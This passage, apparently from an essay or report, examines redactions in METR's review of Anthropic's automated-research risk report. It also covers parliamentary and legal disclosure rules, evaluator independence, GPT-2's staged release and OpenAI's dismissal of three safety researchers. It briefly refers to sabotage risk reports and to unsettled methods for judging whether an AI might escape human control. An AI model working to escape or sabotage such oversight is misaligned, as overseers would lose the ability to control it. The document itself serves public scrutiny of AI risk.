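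The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out. This may be the most serious gap in the public version, because a speed-up that soon levels off is much less alarming than one that continues to grow.

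Readers can examine the AECI analysis more closely, but they still depend on Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when the scores of internal models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that new data may not bring experts into agreement because they disagree about how AI research works, although CSET still thinks better indicators would be valuable. Still, it helps to have more people examine ambiguous evidence,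 because a small team may overlook an interpretation that would be obvious to someone with different assumptions.

### Two versions of one risk report

In August 2026, while METR was at work, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main software. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models were nearing the top score on its most concrete tests, so those tests no longer showed much improvement.

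*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public version with that of a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

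The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made two a threshold in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Readers of the public report learned that Anthropic was below two, but not how close it was or that the company thought it might already be above two.

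Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private central estimate, so it was not false. But the usual reason for redaction does not explain the missing caveat very well. A rival can't build a better model by learning that Anthropic may have exceeded a factor of two, and the caveat has since become public without any obvious harm to Anthropic.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had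 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic might have announced this anyway, since it had new data by November. But METR's access let the public see within three months that Anthropic had been less sure than it sounded.

### When the redactions were small

METR had a better opinion of Anthropic's redactions a year earlier. The company's 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own. Anthropic asked METR to judge how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report.

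METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions in Anthropic's report as fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained models, how its models differed from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, so readers could be reasonably sure that nothing else was missing. METR thought publishing any of these details would have helped transparency or safety very little, or would have done harm.

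The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned capability. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be very dangerous, and METR asked how it had ruled out a dramatic improvement over the previous model. Anthropic showed METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power over that model. METR recommended publishing a summary, and the final report omitted the number but disclosed that METR had received the estimate. Readers therefore had to trust METR on one step of a mostly visible argument, whereas readers of the 2026 assessment have to take most of the strongest evidence on trust.

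Evidence withheld in a separate document is harder to notice than a redacted passage, which leaves a visible gap, because readers may not know the document exists unless somebody tells them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, describes both kinds of withholding. A private supplement contained an internal review, some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up, and the questions from a survey of how employees used AI. The earlier version that METR had seen also contained five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public one.

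OpenAI has made similar arrangements. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what had been left out: details of a questionnaire that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions. A company gives up almost nothing when such a list is published, and readers can use it to judge whether the missing material is minor or central to the argument.

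### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He gave the company a week to supply METR's complete report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In the letter, White justified the redactions as a group rather than one by one.

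Byrne replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. The committee had a duty to scrutinise AI and needed evidence about the risks to the country.

White's argument is much weaker against the second request, because MPs do not train AI models and could help a rival only by leaking. By Conjecture's leak arithmetic, if 15 members and staff read the report and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, there is only a 46% chance that nobody leaks. If one MP and one technical adviser read it under supervision instead, that chance rises to 90%, and they could still tell the committee whether the redactions matched the reasons given.

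Anthropic might reply that METR has already done this, but the company chose METR, which is not an elected body like parliament. A parliament that can see only what a company's chosen evaluator is allowed to disclose has less control than it would want over a technology that the company itself calls dangerous.

The committee may not be able to compel disclosure, because Commons committees can demand documents but have few practical means of enforcing a demand against a foreign company. The US Congress is in a stronger position, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them.

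### Evaluators on the inside

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), a report in Japanese, describes the employee-like access that METR began to receive in October. Its six team members can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. A company that can't suppress a conclusion but can redact facts can still leave the public with very little evidence for that conclusion.

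An evaluator with access can also improve a report before publication. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues, although some in the final version were new. METR had also asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report, a question an outside reader could not pursue.

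METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found problems with its sample size and wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that people judge such things badly.

Critics doubt that this makes METR independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would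 normally have to step aside.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Friendship is harder to rule out, because the few people who can assess frontier models have often worked or studied with the people who build them.

Social ties do not make every finding less believable, however. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has crossed a danger threshold. A neutral evaluator gets the answer right 90% of the time. A friendly one reports a real crossing only half the time, but almost never (2% of the time) reports a crossing that has not happened. The reader's estimate should change as follows:

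| Evaluator's report | Chance of a crossing if the evaluator is neutral | Chance of a crossing if it is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| The company has crossed the threshold | 79% | 91% |
| It has not | 5% | 18% |

A warning from a friendly evaluator is therefore stronger evidence than one from a neutral evaluator, and its reassurance is weaker evidence. If Gyges is right about METR, readers should have more confidence in its finding that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, and less in its finding that the risks were low. But this assumes the company dislikes the warning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in November, and some investors may have been pleased to read that it was improving its models twice as fast as before.

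Anthropic could end the arrangement. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. An evaluator that knows a company can turn it away has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody makes a threat.

### What the law allows a company to redact

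California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

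These rules let an outsider confirm that something is missing and learn roughly what it is and the company's reason for removing it, but not check whether that reason is true. The state's attorney general could check it in an investigation, and the evidence should still exist because of the five-year rule. A company that knows this is less likely to invent a reason.

SB 53 accepts trade secrecy as a sufficient reason for redaction. A company does not have to show that rivals would become dangerous if they learned the secret, or that its commercial interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing. METR applied such a test in 2025, but only because Anthropic asked it to. The redaction rule also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it does not govern what Anthropic cut from METR's assessment.

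SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is therefore better at deterring lies than at making companies publish their doubts. Anthropic, for example, could probably have relied on the exemption for its August wording, since its central estimate was below two.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, developers give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without commercial redactions. The public gets only summaries, published where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and these may leave out commercially sensitive material. The code therefore gives European officials something close to what Byrne has requested. Citizens still have to trust those officials, but the officials work for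 a public authority and their role does not depend on the company's permission.

SB 53 goes a little way in this direction by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. However, a summary written by the company is much less useful than the evidence. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor required by law should be harder to dismiss than an invited one, although the developer may still have some choice over whom it hires.

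### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019, long before developers invited evaluators in, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and asked the public to accept, largely on trust, its decision not to release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected some other groups to be able to reproduce the work.

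Critics immediately suspected hype, and some researchers thought GPT-2 was only a modest advance. OpenAI had briefed journalists before most researchers could read the paper, so many people first learned of the model from alarming headlines. Other critics complained that academics could not study the risks of a model they did not have.

OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in May and August and the full one in November, and gave some outside researchers access in the meantime. A team at Cornell University found that people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model, and also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

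Other people had already rebuilt GPT-2. In June 2019, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He argued that laboratories should be able to withhold a model while they consider whether to release it, without someone else immediately making that decision for them. His model was also weaker than the original.

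In August, about six months after OpenAI withheld its model, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of it, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. They thought publication was reasonable because others could do the same, and because researchers could use such models to detect machine-written text.

Gokaslan and Cohen's replication performed about as well as OpenAI's original model, which confirmed that the method worked as OpenAI had described. The fear of misuse was harder to test. Nothing terrible seems to have followed the release, and Sam Altman now considers the worry misplaced. Nobody knows how much the delay helped, although researchers used part of it to develop ways of detecting the model's output.

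Outsiders have far less chance of repeating this today. Two graduates can't train a frontier model for $50,000, and no amount of money would let them replicate a study of how fast Anthropic's internal research is moving. Replication was the cheapest way to test a laboratory's claims, and it has largely disappeared at the frontier, so evaluators with access are much more important than they were in 2019.

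### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inside access depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

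The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. An outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what OpenAI had agreed to share with METR, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to decide between the accounts. Much of that is presumably confidential, but OpenAI could say more without revealing the information, for example by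 publishing the rule and asking somebody independent to judge whether the researchers broke it.

The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI was justified. Employees elsewhere do not know exactly what the three did, so the safest course for them is to tell evaluators as little as possible. METR's assessment of Anthropic included about fifteen interviews, and its value depended partly on how frankly people spoke. If employees give only approved answers, an evaluator learns little beyond what the company says publicly.

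SB 53 offers only limited protection in such cases. It forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. A company that invites evaluators could close this gap by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss and promising not to punish honest mistakes, as Conjecture did in its policy on leaks.

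### Secrecy with and without an explanation

Secrecy can harm the credibility of safety research even when a laboratory explains it. When OpenAI withheld the larger GPT-2 models, it explained its decision at some length, but many researchers still didn't believe the explanation. Outsiders could not test the reason OpenAI gave, and a laboratory that wanted publicity might have given the same one. OpenAI's position became more convincing as other people obtained the larger models and published what they found.

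OpenAI also gave a reason for dismissing the three researchers, but again nobody outside can check it. An explanation is most helpful when people could later find out that it was false. For example, if a lab said, "We removed three details of our training method, and METR has read them," METR could contradict it. Outsiders can't test a statement like "We acted on a breach of trust" in this way, at least while the facts stay private.

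METR's 2026 assessment is the best evidence that people can trust research they mostly can't see. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence, yet many people took the findings seriously. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. METR had said plainly what it could not show, and it had a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. Many of these readers could also accept the conclusion easily because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things. A redacted report that contradicted what most experts believed would be a harder test of that trust.

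Outsiders may also trust a verdict without being able to use the research behind it. Several weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too soon to talk about auditing AI companies. Financial auditors can work in private because everyone knows the accounting rules they apply. Researchers have not agreed on methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have to develop those methods by criticising each other's evidence.

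On this argument, an evaluator can make a company's statements about a particular model more believable, but the field still needs to see enough of the evidence to learn how to judge the next model. A company could meet part of that need by publishing evidence once it no longer helps rivals. Data on how a laboratory did its research in 2024 may be of little use to a competitor in 2027, but would still help researchers find out which early signs of acceleration were reliable.
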